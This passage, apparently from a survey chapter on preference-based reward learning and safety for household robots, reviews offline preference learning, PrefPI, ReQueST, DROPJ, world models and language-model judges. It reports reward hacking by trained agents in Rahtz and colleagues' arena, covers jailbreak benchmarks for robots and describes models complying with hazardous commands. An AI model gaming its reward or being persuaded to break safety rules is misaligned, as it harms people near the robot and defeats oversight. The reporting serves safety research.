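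The result is much worse if a run counts only when every stage succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that a task with H stages can then require on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when the recordings cover every step well and the same action always has the same effect. Suppose each stage offers two actions, only one of which works, and the recorded robot chose at random. With 20 stages, only about one run in a million succeeds, and a failed run doesn't show which stage went wrong. Many chores work this way. For example, making tea fails if the water is left out, even if every other step is done correctly. Labelling each stage separately would avoid the problem, but it takes more of the person's time.

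### Good scores from useless rewards

In 2023, Shin and colleagues found that many of the standard benchmarks couldn't measure offline preference learning. They replaced the true rewards in the recordings with a constant or zero, then trained policies as usual. The table shows scores for three of the simulated tasks. Higher is better, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
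| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopping robot, medium-quality recordings | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Running robot, expert recordings | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Medium-sized maze | 135 | 31 | 35 |

The hopping and running robots did slightly better with a constant reward, which contains no information about the task. Offline algorithms stay close to the behaviour in their data, so with competent recordings they work much like imitation. The true reward mattered in the maze because its recordings showed trips to random places. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes such results to the algorithms' pessimism about unrecorded actions, combined with recordings that already favour good behaviour. This could protect a household robot from a faulty reward model, but it also means a high score may not show whether the robot learned what people wanted.

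Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on tasks where useless rewards clearly hurt performance, and designed some new ones. In one, the recordings showed a simulated object moving between random points in an open area. One researcher preferred clips in which it moved counter-clockwise, and the trained policy made it circle the area indefinitely, although no recording contained a full circle. In another, the recordings came from random movements of a cart with a pole attached. The cart balanced the pole for an average of 23 steps out of 200 in the recordings and 111 after training. In a small pilot study, all six participants managed to teach the circling behaviour.

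Only the whole runs these policies produced were new. The recordings already contained short stretches of every part of the circle, and training joined them together. The mug robot could similarly combine a gentle grip from one recording with a wide path around the kettle from another.

### Learning from ten comparisons

By 2026, researchers needed far fewer comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested their method, OPRIDE, on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with ten comparisons per task. It averaged 65.3 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, while Shin and colleagues' 2023 method averaged 30.4. Much of the gain seems to come from choosing more useful comparisons. On a peg-insertion task, OPRIDE scored 79.0, but 13.8 with randomly chosen comparisons. OPRIDE still scored below 28 in the two largest simulated mazes.

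The benchmark problem also persists. On an object-pushing task, Yang and colleagues scored 59.1 with OPRIDE and 57.5 with a reward of zero everywhere. On a football task, OPRIDE scored 45.4, and a policy trained on the true reward with its sign reversed scored 44.0. On a sweeping task, however, OPRIDE scored 78.5, and none of the wrong rewards scored above 29.

Offline preference learning has also worked on a physical arm. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered the arm from a keyboard to record 50 runs of each of two tasks, lifting a banana and opening a drawer. About half of the runs succeeded. A person then compared five pairs of clips for the banana task and ten pairs for the drawer task.

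To stretch these few answers, the team used a network pretrained on videos of people to measure how alike two clips are, then labelled thousands of other pairs automatically. Suppose a new clip X matches the preferred clip in a labelled pair with a probability of 80% and the rejected clip with 20%, and for another new clip Y the figures are reversed. The score in favour of X is:

0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6

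A perfect match would score 1, and the method discards pairs whose scores are too close to zero. Each policy then attempted each task ten times:

| Training | Lift the banana | Open the drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 20% | 40% |
| Human comparisons only | 50% | 50% |
| Human and automatic comparisons | 80% | 70% |

The lead over imitation on the banana task is probably real, but the other differences could be chance because there were so few attempts. The reward model trained on human comparisons alone gave high scores to part of a failed banana lift, the kind of error that offline training can't correct. Luu and colleagues warn that biases in the video network can also carry over into the reward, and they recommend careful evaluation before any safety-critical use. That caution is justified, since 29 of their 60 runs on the real arm failed.

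### Steering a robot beyond its recordings

All of these methods need recordings that contain the pieces of the desired behaviour. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026), which reuses preference labels from one task on another, lists this requirement among its limitations. If every recorded lift reaches about 10 centimetres, a person can choose the highest of them but not a 20-centimetre lift.

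Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, tried to get past this limit. They define a policy's effective support as the set of trajectories whose probability density is above some small threshold. A trajectory outside it is so unlikely that it may never appear in a batch of rollouts. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The current policy produces a batch of rollouts.
2. The user picks the best ones.
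3. Training teaches one network to produce two kinds of behaviour: the user's picks when a special marker accompanies the instruction, and all successful behaviour so far when it doesn't.
4. A technique called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two, and the result is the next policy.

Choosing the best rollouts favours better behaviour without anyone having to give it a number. Let F(u) be the proportion of the current policy's rollouts that the user likes no better than a rollout of quality u. If the user picks the best m out of N, the chance that this rollout is among them is:

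g(u) = Σ (from j = 0 to m − 1) C(N − 1, j) · (1 − F(u))^j · F(u)^(N − 1 − j)

Here j counts the other rollouts that are better, and C(N − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose them. When the user picks the best of three, N is 3 and m is 1, so j can only be 0 and the formula shrinks to:

g(u) = F(u)²

A rollout wins only if neither of the other two is better. A median rollout, with F at 0.5, wins 25% of the time. One that beats 90% of rollouts wins 81% of the time, and one that beats only 10% wins 1% of the time.

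Guidance with strength w multiplies the old probability of each trajectory by g(u)^w and rescales the results to sum to one. When w is 1, the new policy imitates the winners, and its rollouts would on average beat 75% of the old policy's. When w is 5, the strength Rho and colleagues used with vision-language-action models, they would beat about 92%.

This calculation can make rare behaviour common, but it can't create anything new, because a trajectory with a probability of zero stays at zero. The new behaviour comes from how the team applies guidance in practice. At each step of flow matching, the network predicts two velocities, and the policy follows:

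v = v_all + w · (v_preferred − v_all)

If the network predicts 3.0 for all successful behaviour and 3.4 for the preferred behaviour, and w is 5, the policy uses 5.0, which is higher than both. This is the same kind of guess as the reward model's guess about very fast carrying. But in PrefPI, the robot tries the result in the next loop, and the user picks from what actually happens.

In tests on a real robot arm that moves a cube onto a plate, the cube's average maximum height rose from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres after three loops of 50 labelled trajectories each. Separate experiments cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds and made the robot throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Success rates stayed above 90% in most loops.

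It is less clear how new the higher lifts were. The starting policy's heights had a standard deviation of about 27% of their average, so 19.8 centimetres is roughly three standard deviations above that average. If the heights followed a normal distribution, about one original rollout in a thousand would have reached that height. The evidence of new behaviour is stronger in simulation, where the trajectories before and after training hardly overlapped.

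Aggressive steering in simulation reduced task success by 20–30%. On one task where a robot had to take a detour before lifting an object, only about 30% of attempts succeeded. The starting policy for that task had made almost the same detour every time. To test whether this lack of variation mattered, Rho and colleagues trained two policies on lifts that averaged 15 centimetres. The policy trained on heights from 12.5 to 17.5 centimetres later reached about 24 centimetres with more than 85% success, while the one trained on 14 to 16 centimetres reached only about 20, with roughly 50% success. Even a method designed to go beyond the starting policy's range of behaviour therefore depends on how varied that behaviour is.

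The preferences in the simulated tests were also simple. A program ranked the rollouts by measurements such as the greatest height a bowl reached, so the results don't show how well the method would learn from a person whose preferences were less consistent.

PrefPI went beyond its recorded demonstrations by running new trials. It also needed guidance, because repeatedly imitating the best new trials without it barely changed the robot's behaviour in simulated tests. Guidance led to more extreme motions, and the trials gave the user new motions to choose from. The higher lifts took 150 new trials on the physical arm, with each loop moving it further from the motions it had learned from demonstrations. In the throwing experiment, the team laid out a towel to soften the landing.

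## Asking people about imagined behaviour

In PrefPI's tests, the user could judge a higher lift or a longer throw only after the arm had made it. A world model can show the user the motion beforehand. It is a learned simulator that predicts what the robot would observe next, given the current observation and an action. Feeding each prediction back in with another action produces a whole imagined run. A person can then reject a run in which the robot drops a mug, without the robot having to drop a real one.

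*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea in a training method called ReQueST. The learner starts with no reward function, no list of dangers and no simulator, but it can query a user who recognises good and unsafe outcomes.

### How ReQueST works

The method begins with recordings of movement in the environment. Reddy and colleagues mostly used random actions, though they say safe demonstrations or records of past failures would also do. The world model they train on these recordings gives a probability to any imagined trajectory τ:

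p(τ) ∝ p(s_0) · Π p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The first factor measures how plausible the starting situation is, and the others measure how plausible each result is, given the action before it. The formula doesn't score the actions themselves. Opening the gripper in mid-air is foolish, but a falling mug is a plausible result, so the run can still have a high probability.

The user then labels each step of an imagined run as good, unsafe or neutral, and several copies of a reward model learn to predict the labels. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons between runs could replace the labels. In their navigation task, a good step is worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. If the reward model gives a step a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe, the step therefore scores −1.

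Most randomly chosen runs would teach the reward model little, so ReQueST searches for four kinds of run:

- Uncertain runs are those on which the copies of the reward model disagree most, so the user's answer is likely to change the scores.
- Apparently excellent runs have the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has wrongly learned that a high mug is a good mug, this search produces a robot that holds it in the air forever, and the user can mark the run down before a real arm tries it.
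- Apparently terrible runs have the lowest predicted reward. They add accidents to training data that would otherwise contain few, and they let the user check what the reward model counts as dangerous.
- Novel runs differ as much as possible from those the user has already labelled. They help most early in training, when the copies' disagreement is a poor guide to what the reward model doesn't know.

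A search for extremes can easily end in nonsense, such as a mug that jumps from the table to the shelf. ReQueST therefore adds a realism term and looks for the run that maximises:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J measures how well the run fits one of the four descriptions, and λ sets how much realism matters. Suppose the run with the jumping mug has a J of 5 and a log-probability of −20, while a run in which the mug slips from a loose grip has a J of 3 and a log-probability of −5. With λ at 0, the search picks the jumping mug. With λ at 0.2, the totals are 1 and 2, so the user sees the slipping mug. If λ is too high, the search produces only ordinary runs.

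Once the user is satisfied with the reward model, the robot uses it to plan with a method called model predictive control. It predicts the results of possible action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards for each, starts on the sequence with the highest total, and then plans again from the new situation.

### A trap that practice never reached

The best-known ReQueST result comes from a simple task in which a point moves around a square that contains a goal and a circular trap. During training, the point starts in the lower left corner, near the goal. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to go around the trap.

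Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two methods that gathered runs to label in the training environment, one by moving at random and the other by pursuing the reward learned so far. Neither tended to reach the trap, so their reward models detected none of the unsafe positions, and their policies ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected all of the unsafe positions, and its policy never entered the trap.

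The search for runs with high predicted reward also exposed an error in the reward model. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, so the model predicted that positions beyond the goal would be even better. The search then turned up the far corner, the user labelled it neutral, and the error disappeared.

This experiment is weak evidence about robots. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the user. The researchers also wrote the rules of movement by hand, set λ to 0 and made each imagined run one step long, so the experiment did not test a learned world model or the realism term. With λ at 0, a single imagined step could jump straight into the trap. When the test started in the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods.

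A car-racing video game was a harder test because the world model had to predict images. ReQueST again beat the methods that relied on practice in the game, and it worked best when every imagined step followed the world model's predictions. Leaving out the apparently terrible runs hurt performance most, since the car rarely left the road unless the search sent it there.

### Real people and a cliff edge

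In 2022, Rahtz and colleagues tried ReQueST with human judges in a three-dimensional arena. An agent, the simulated body that the policy controls, had to collect three apples. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors first steered the agent for a total of 160 hours. They were told to explore as widely as possible without falling, and they produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each. A world model learned from these recordings to predict the agent's camera view.

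One contractor then spent ten hours judging imagined clips. For each clip, the contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment, with high values near an apple and the lowest value as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. The reward model trained on those clips rated half of the next 200 as excellent and half as terrible.

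When the team replaced the curves with labels of good, unsafe and neutral, as in the original ReQueST, the agent barely collected one apple. Only about ten of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples of success.

With the curves, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than ordinary reinforcement learning, which had more than 900 even in the best case. Every fall in ReQueST's training data was a contractor's mistake while recording. Rahtz and colleagues say they made little effort to prevent these mistakes and that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. On a physical robot, each mistake would be a real accident with a person at the controls. The safer agent was also less capable, collecting two apples on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three.

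In another version of the arena, the reward that the environment sent to the agent depended on the distance between two red blocks. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to push the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and it collected hardly any apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its reward came from human judgements and the contractor had marked contact with the blocks as bad.

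ReQueST was also vulnerable to reward hacking. The team had programmed a bonus for eating an apple, triggered when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected it by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

Rahtz and colleagues left open what would go wrong on a real task such as robotics, but their set-up suggests two problems. Planning 15 seconds of movement took about 15 minutes on 50 machines, which is about 60 times slower than real time and too slow for an arm that has to react. They also chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best. They acknowledge that nobody could do this in the real world, where each run would carry the risks of trial and error.

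### Playing inside the world model

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) replaces ReQueST's search with a person. In its method, DROPJ, the user drives a car inside the world model with the arrow keys and deliberately does dangerous things. The program cuts these drives into short clips and shows them in pairs.

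For each pair, the user says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the user picks the better one, and if both are unsafe, they tie. The reason for a choice changes how strongly it counts:

loss = −μ log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A)

μ is 1 when A wins on safety and 0.75 when A wins for any other reason, such as speed. The loss for a single pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals μ. For a choice about speed, training therefore stops widening the gap between the two scores at about 1.1, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives 75%. For a choice about safety, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so an unsafe clip can end up much further below a safe one than a slow clip does below a fast one.

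Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem stating that such reward models prioritise safety. Their argument shows that the loss gives more weight to safety choices, but it doesn't rule out a policy that takes an unsafe step for a large enough gain elsewhere.

In a test of DROPJ on the car-racing game, a real person answered 500 questions in about 66 minutes. The resulting car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone, but it covered less of the track than the best of those cars. Playing in the world model saved a lot of time. DROPJ's user drove for five minutes, whereas ReQueST's user would have waited four hours for the 75 clips used for its best model, because each clip took over three minutes to compose.

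A second person repeated the labelling, and the car trained on those answers never touched the grass. Of the pairs both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of those involving danger and 23% of the rest. This is encouraging for safety training, but the method relies heavily on correct answers about danger. It failed when the team deliberately reversed 15% of them, though it still worked with errors in 60% of the other answers.

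With several hazards, the user names the most serious one in the pair, and each hazard has its own μ. This lets developers rank hazards, which SafeVLA's limit on total violations couldn't do. But one hazard can lead to another. When the team gave collisions with other cars less weight than potholes and grass, the car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them.

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe the training as completely safe because the car learns only inside the world model. However, they built that model from 600 drives in the game itself, and in some of these they drove unsafely on purpose. They have not yet tried DROPJ on a physical robot.

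### Video models and hand-built simulators

ReQueST's early world models produced small, blurry pictures of one environment. Newer world models start from video generators trained on huge amounts of footage, and developers use them to train and test vision-language-action models (VLAs).

*WMPO* (2025) describes training a VLA entirely inside such a model, with a small reward model to evaluate the imagined runs. It reports better results than reinforcement learning without a world model, in simulation and on real robots, and some ability to recover from mistakes. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a video model to predict both the next images and whether the task succeeded. Both projects optimise task success, so neither shows that a VLA can learn what a particular user considers dangerous.

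The usual alternative is a hand-built simulator, in which engineers model each object and a program calculates its motion from the equations of physics. SafeVLA's 15 million practice steps took place in one. Hand-built simulators have a major advantage for safety because the equations for a falling mug apply even if nobody has ever recorded a mug falling. They also provide the force of a collision, which a video model doesn't.

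But a hand-built simulator needs the right shapes, weights and friction for everything in the scene. Any mismatch adds to the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and on the robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) explains that soft objects and people are especially hard to simulate. Making the images look real enough can take experts months.

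The team adapted Google's Veo 2 video generator to robots. The adapted model takes images from four cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions, and predicts what all four cameras will see. The researchers ran eight versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) in the video model and on a real two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. For familiar tasks, they used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed a success.

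The video model ranked the eight versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. A developer can use the ranking to choose between two policies, but not to determine whether the better one injures someone once in 500 runs or once in 100,000.

The team also used an image editor to put unfamiliar objects into the scenes, then recreated the edited scenes on real tables. The video model correctly predicted that success would fall most when the robot had to handle a new object, less when the background was new, and least when there were extra toys on the table. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached for a familiar banana.

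For safety tests, the researchers looked for scenes where the danger depends on what the robot does, such as a request to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles is hazardous. They found unsafe behaviour in the generated videos and reproduced examples on the physical robot. This confirms that some of the predicted dangers are real, but it doesn't measure how many the video model misses, because nobody knows to recreate a failure that never appeared in a video.

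### Errors in the dangerous states

The main objection to learning from imagined runs is that the world model's predictions are worst where mistakes do the most harm. Careful people record few accidents, so the model has the least evidence about spills and collisions. As a result, the user may judge accidents that would never happen and approve motions that would cause real ones.

Safe recordings generally contain few dangerous states, but developers can add some without hurting anyone. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest including past failures and controlled accidents, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Similarly, a kettle can be filled with cold water instead of hot, since both spill in much the same way and the user knows that hot water would burn. Video generators may also have learned about falling and breaking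 from footage of other things. None of these sources covers every hazard in a particular home, and dropping plastic cups doesn't show how porcelain shatters.

There is also good evidence that world models make more mistakes where data are scarce. Liu and colleagues report that video models follow a robot's actions imprecisely when an attempt narrowly fails. The mug robot, for example, might release a mug a centimetre from the edge of the shelf. Hazards that are out of view cause further errors. In Rahtz and colleagues' arena, if the red blocks were out of view at the start, the world model generated blocks in arbitrary places. The team changed the starting positions so that the blocks were more likely to be visible, but developers can't control where a child stands in a kitchen.

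A robot doesn't necessarily need accurate predictions of an accident to avoid one, so the objection is weaker where it assumes otherwise. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every recording that contained a fall or contact with a block. They then retrained the world model, collected new human judgements and trained new reward models. The agent's safety in the arena didn't change significantly. The world model only had to show the edge getting closer, because the contractor had already given the lowest score before the agent went over.

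This reply works when danger is visible before it becomes harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens. They suggest that such a robot might still do well by staying close to behaviour that people approved, but they don't expect this to work when the hazard lies on the way to the goal, as the red blocks did.

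Users can skip a clip if the prediction is visibly wrong, for example when an imagined mug dissolves into the table. Out of 600 pairs in the DROPJ experiment, both labellers skipped 172, some because of such errors and others because the choice was unclear. But if the world model wrongly shows a full cup of tea staying level while the arm swings it round quickly, the clip looks fine, so the user approves it and the reward model learns that fast swings are safe.

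Users can help correct the world model as well as the reward. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) asks users which of two imagined runs is more realistic instead of which is better, because a false prediction can look like success. In a maze, a run that passes through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so someone asked to choose the better run might prefer it and reinforce the error.

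Their formula replaces the reward in Bradley–Terry with the log-probability that the world model gives to a run's transitions:

P(A more realistic than B) = σ( Σ_A log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − Σ_B log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) )

Suppose A shows a mug resting on the shelf and B shows the mug sinking through it. If the sums are −6 for A and −4 for B, the formula gives only a 12% chance that a person will call A more realistic. If the person does choose A, training makes the transitions in A more probable relative to those in B.

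Each answer contains very little information about how the world works. Learning simple puzzle worlds from scratch required about a million comparisons to reach the same accuracy as learning from 1,000 recorded transitions. In the DROPJ experiment, each preference took about seven seconds. At that rate, a million would take more than 80 days without a break.

Repairing an existing world model takes much less human effort. RENEW trains several copies of the model and directs more questions to situations where their predictions differ. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons, or about three hours of answers, raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions covered randomly chosen situations. If errors were independent, the chance of an error-free 20-step imagined run would rise from 7% to 57% with RENEW.

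A program that knew the true rules supplied all of these answers, and a maze is far simpler than a kitchen. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also aim to fix only obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls. They explicitly exclude subtle physics such as fluid motion, so their method isn't meant to fix mistakes like the swinging cup of tea.

*Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robot video. The system generates several futures from the same starting images and actions, then trains the world model on comparisons between them. The feedback covers visual accuracy and whether the video shows the right progress on the task. Using both kinds of feedback produced better-rated videos than visual feedback alone, but a better-rated video may still leave out a harmful outcome such as a spill.

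New recordings can correct errors that nobody notices in a video. Liu and colleagues use them because training changes the policy, so a world model that matched the old policy's behaviour may not match the new policy's. They feed rollouts from each improved policy back into the world model, then train the policy again. On a physical robot, those rollouts must be real trials to show whether the tea spills.

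## Language models as judges of robot behaviour

Recorded, imagined and real runs all need a judge. DROPJ's user took seven seconds per answer, and at that rate a person would need about 19 hours to make 10,000 comparisons. A vision-language model can make the same comparisons from images of the runs, and chatbot developers already use one language model to judge another's answers.

One reason to trust a language model to judge robots is that its training text may have taught it much of what people want from them. People have written a great deal about spilled tea, broken crockery and careless movers. But the model still has to tell from a few images whether a particular motion was good. Its judgements also have to hold for force, contact and timing, which people seldom write about, and stay reliable when a policy is trained to score well on them.

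### Comparing two attempts

RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, asks a vision-language model to compare images from two attempts at a task, then trains a reward model on the answers. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, kept the judge but dropped the reward model. Their method, PLARE, works on a fixed set of recordings:

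1. Pick two segments and take the first, middle and last image of each.
2. Give these images and a one-line description of the task to Gemini, Google's vision-language model, and ask it to describe and compare the segments.
3. Ask Gemini to turn its answer into a label: first better, second better or no difference.
4. Discard the ties and train the policy on the remaining pairs with contrastive preference learning.

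The team tested PLARE on four simulated Meta-World tasks with 10,000 comparisons each. Gemini took about ten hours to label 10,000 pairs, or 3.6 seconds per pair. That is no faster than the contractors who judged clips in 2017, but no person had to do the labelling. The table shows how often Gemini's labels were correct and how often each trained policy succeeded. The last column gives the result of the same training with correct labels.

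| Task | Gemini's labels correct | Imitation | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 62% | 67% | 85% | 87% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69% | 49% | 65% | 66% | 84% |
| Slide a plate to a goal | 81% | 39% | 49% | 59% | 57% |
| Open a safe door | 70% | 58% | 65% | 71% | 85% |

Random guessing would get half of the labels right, so Gemini made a lot of mistakes. Training can still work with such labels if the mistakes are random. If Gemini picks the better of two similar clips 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 70%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the clips' scores. Correct labels would widen the gap, but the better clip still scores higher. Consistent mistakes do more harm. If Gemini always preferred clips in which the arm hid the puck from the camera, the policy would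 learn to hide the puck.

This may be why labels of almost the same accuracy had such different effects. Training on Gemini's labels instead of correct ones lowered the policy's success rate by 2 percentage points on the drawer, 14 on the door and 18 on the puck, although success rates also varied by several points between training runs.

PLARE's average success rate was 70.0%, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F. Part of this lead comes from picking the best of several training settings for each task. With one setting throughout, PLARE's average would be 68.7%. Luu and colleagues also note that RL-VLM-F was designed for live practice and that its reward model may need more tuning to work on recordings. On a physical arm, with 100 recordings and 1,000 labels from Gemini, PLARE succeeded more often than the other methods that relied on a pretrained model's feedback, but the test covered only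 two simple tasks, with ten attempts at each.

A judge trained on robot videos may make fewer mistakes. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained one on 45 Meta-World tasks without human labels. A program produced expert, half-finished and random runs of each task, so the team knew in advance which were better. The judge also learned to prefer a run of the requested task to a run of a different one, and to rate two clips equally when the instruction was unrelated to either.

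On five new tasks, VLP's labels agreed with the simulator's reward 97.4% of the time. The pairs may have been easier to judge than PLARE's, since a finished run is easy to tell from a random one. Policies trained on 100 of these labels succeeded in 83.8% of attempts, compared with 78.0% for policies trained on the simulator's labels. The VLP team suspects that the simulator's reward describes some tasks poorly. If so, agreement with that reward only roughly measures how good a judge is.

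In one of the team's tests, VLP's accuracy stayed at 97.0% when the instruction named the wrong colour for an object. The team counts this as good generalisation, but it could also mean that VLP ignores colour. Such a judge might approve when a robot fetches the red mug after its owner asked for the blue one.

### Scoring progress

Comparing two runs shows which was better, but not when the worse one went wrong. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to score a run at every moment. Their data included more than a million recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot, and many of the recordings showed failures.

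For a successful demonstration, the target score at image t out of T is simply t/T, so a robot halfway through placing a mug should score 0.5. This doesn't work for a failed run, in which the robot may pick up the mug, drop it and pick it up again. From failures, the model learns only which of two runs is better. The team created these comparisons without human raters:

- A successful run beats a failed run at the same task.
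- A run of the requested task beats a run of a different task.
- A normal video beats one that plays partly backwards, which looks like a robot undoing its own work.

To test the scores, the team used 976 new recordings from three institutions and checked whether the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful runs in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

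A model trained only on progress targets scored 0.31. Adding comparisons between successful runs and the altered videos raised this to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. RoboReward, the best competing model, scored 0.50, or 75% of pairs. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model not specially trained for the task, scored 0.19, or about 60%. Robometer's advantage therefore depends heavily on robot data, including many failed runs.

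The team then used Robometer as the reward for reinforcement learning on a real arm. In at most 45 minutes of practice, the success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward was the judge. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the difference between the judges on the simple task could be chance, but Robometer's improvement over the starting policy is almost certainly real.

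People only had to put the objects back between attempts. But Robometer saves judging time without reducing trial risk.

### Writing the reward as code

Eureka, which Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2023, used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions. GPT-4 received a task description and the simulator's source code, and wrote several candidates as short programs. The system trained a policy on each one and kept the reward whose policy did best. GPT-4 then received a summary of how training had gone and wrote improved versions. The final rewards produced better policies than human experts' rewards on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks.

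This approach produces no labels to check, so it has to be evaluated by the performance of the trained policy. An engineer can read the reward code, and the code can use any quantity the simulator calculates, including force. A reward for the mug robot could subtract a point whenever the contact force exceeds 200 newtons, which no judge could do from images alone.

Eureka's approach is harder to use on a physical robot. Luu and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need access to the simulator's code and usually require several complete rounds of reinforcement learning to find a reward that works. On a real arm, each round would carry the risks of trial and error. Eureka also chose between rewards using a success measure that people had written beforehand. If that measure counts a mug on the shelf as a success however hard it landed, nothing in the search favours a gentle placement.

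### Checking plans against written rules

A language model can also check a robot's plan before the robot moves. *EMBGuard* (2026) gives the example of a plan to clean a kitchen sink with an electric blender in it. Soaking a sponge and wiping the sink are usually harmless, but here the robot has to move the blender first. A model that has learned from text about electricity and water might recognise this danger, which a fixed list of forbidden actions would miss.

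Google DeepMind has built a series of tests for such judgements, called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first version and reported experiments on robot constitutions, which are written rules for a model to apply to the situations it meets. Automatic amendments to one computer-generated constitution raised its agreement with the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

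*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. One part tests whether a model can estimate the risk and severity of an injury. In another, the model watches videos of accidents and must identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. The third part tests whether a model obeys the limits of a particular robot. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the robot may lift up to 10 kilograms with one arm, must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20, and may not lift more than 20. The model must look at a picture and point out the objects that meet these limits, so it has to guess their weight from how they look.

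According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, models did better with text than with video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific robot. Small models that could run on the robot itself did worse than large ones in data centres. These results fit the suspicion that language models are better at answering general questions about danger than at assessing a particular scene.

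In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that directs a robot's actions. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* says the test checks whether the model refuses unsafe commands, points out impossible tasks and asks a person for help. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says the company's latest reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it continue only when the area was clear.

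The newest part, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared in November 2026 and tests resistance to attempts to persuade a robot to break its safety rules. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model. At that rate, one attempt in 200 would still succeed, and a person can try repeatedly.

A model that recognises a danger won't necessarily act on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that on SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 450 hazardous household tasks, models refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In a 2025 test, even models that were good at spotting hazards refused almost no hazardous instructions.

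Current models do better on at least some instructions. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a test in which four of six recent models refused, in most trials, to mutilate a human-shaped object. But *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that refusals in conversation do not carry over when the same kind of model controls a robot. Its tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner and a lithium battery into a pot of water. A developer who tests a judge only by asking it questions may therefore overestimate how safe the robot will be.

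Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes these checks as one layer among several, along with physical and operational safeguards, none of which is a perfect barrier. The other layers matter because a robot can carry out a sensible plan badly, for example by following every rule about where to put a mug but crushing it.

### Force, contact and timing

Text is probably most useful for serious accidents, because people write reports when someone gets hurt. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues based the tests in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* on such reports. People don't report minor errors, such as setting a mug down slightly too hard. Most people know from handling objects how firmly to grip them and when to let go, but few ever describe this in words.

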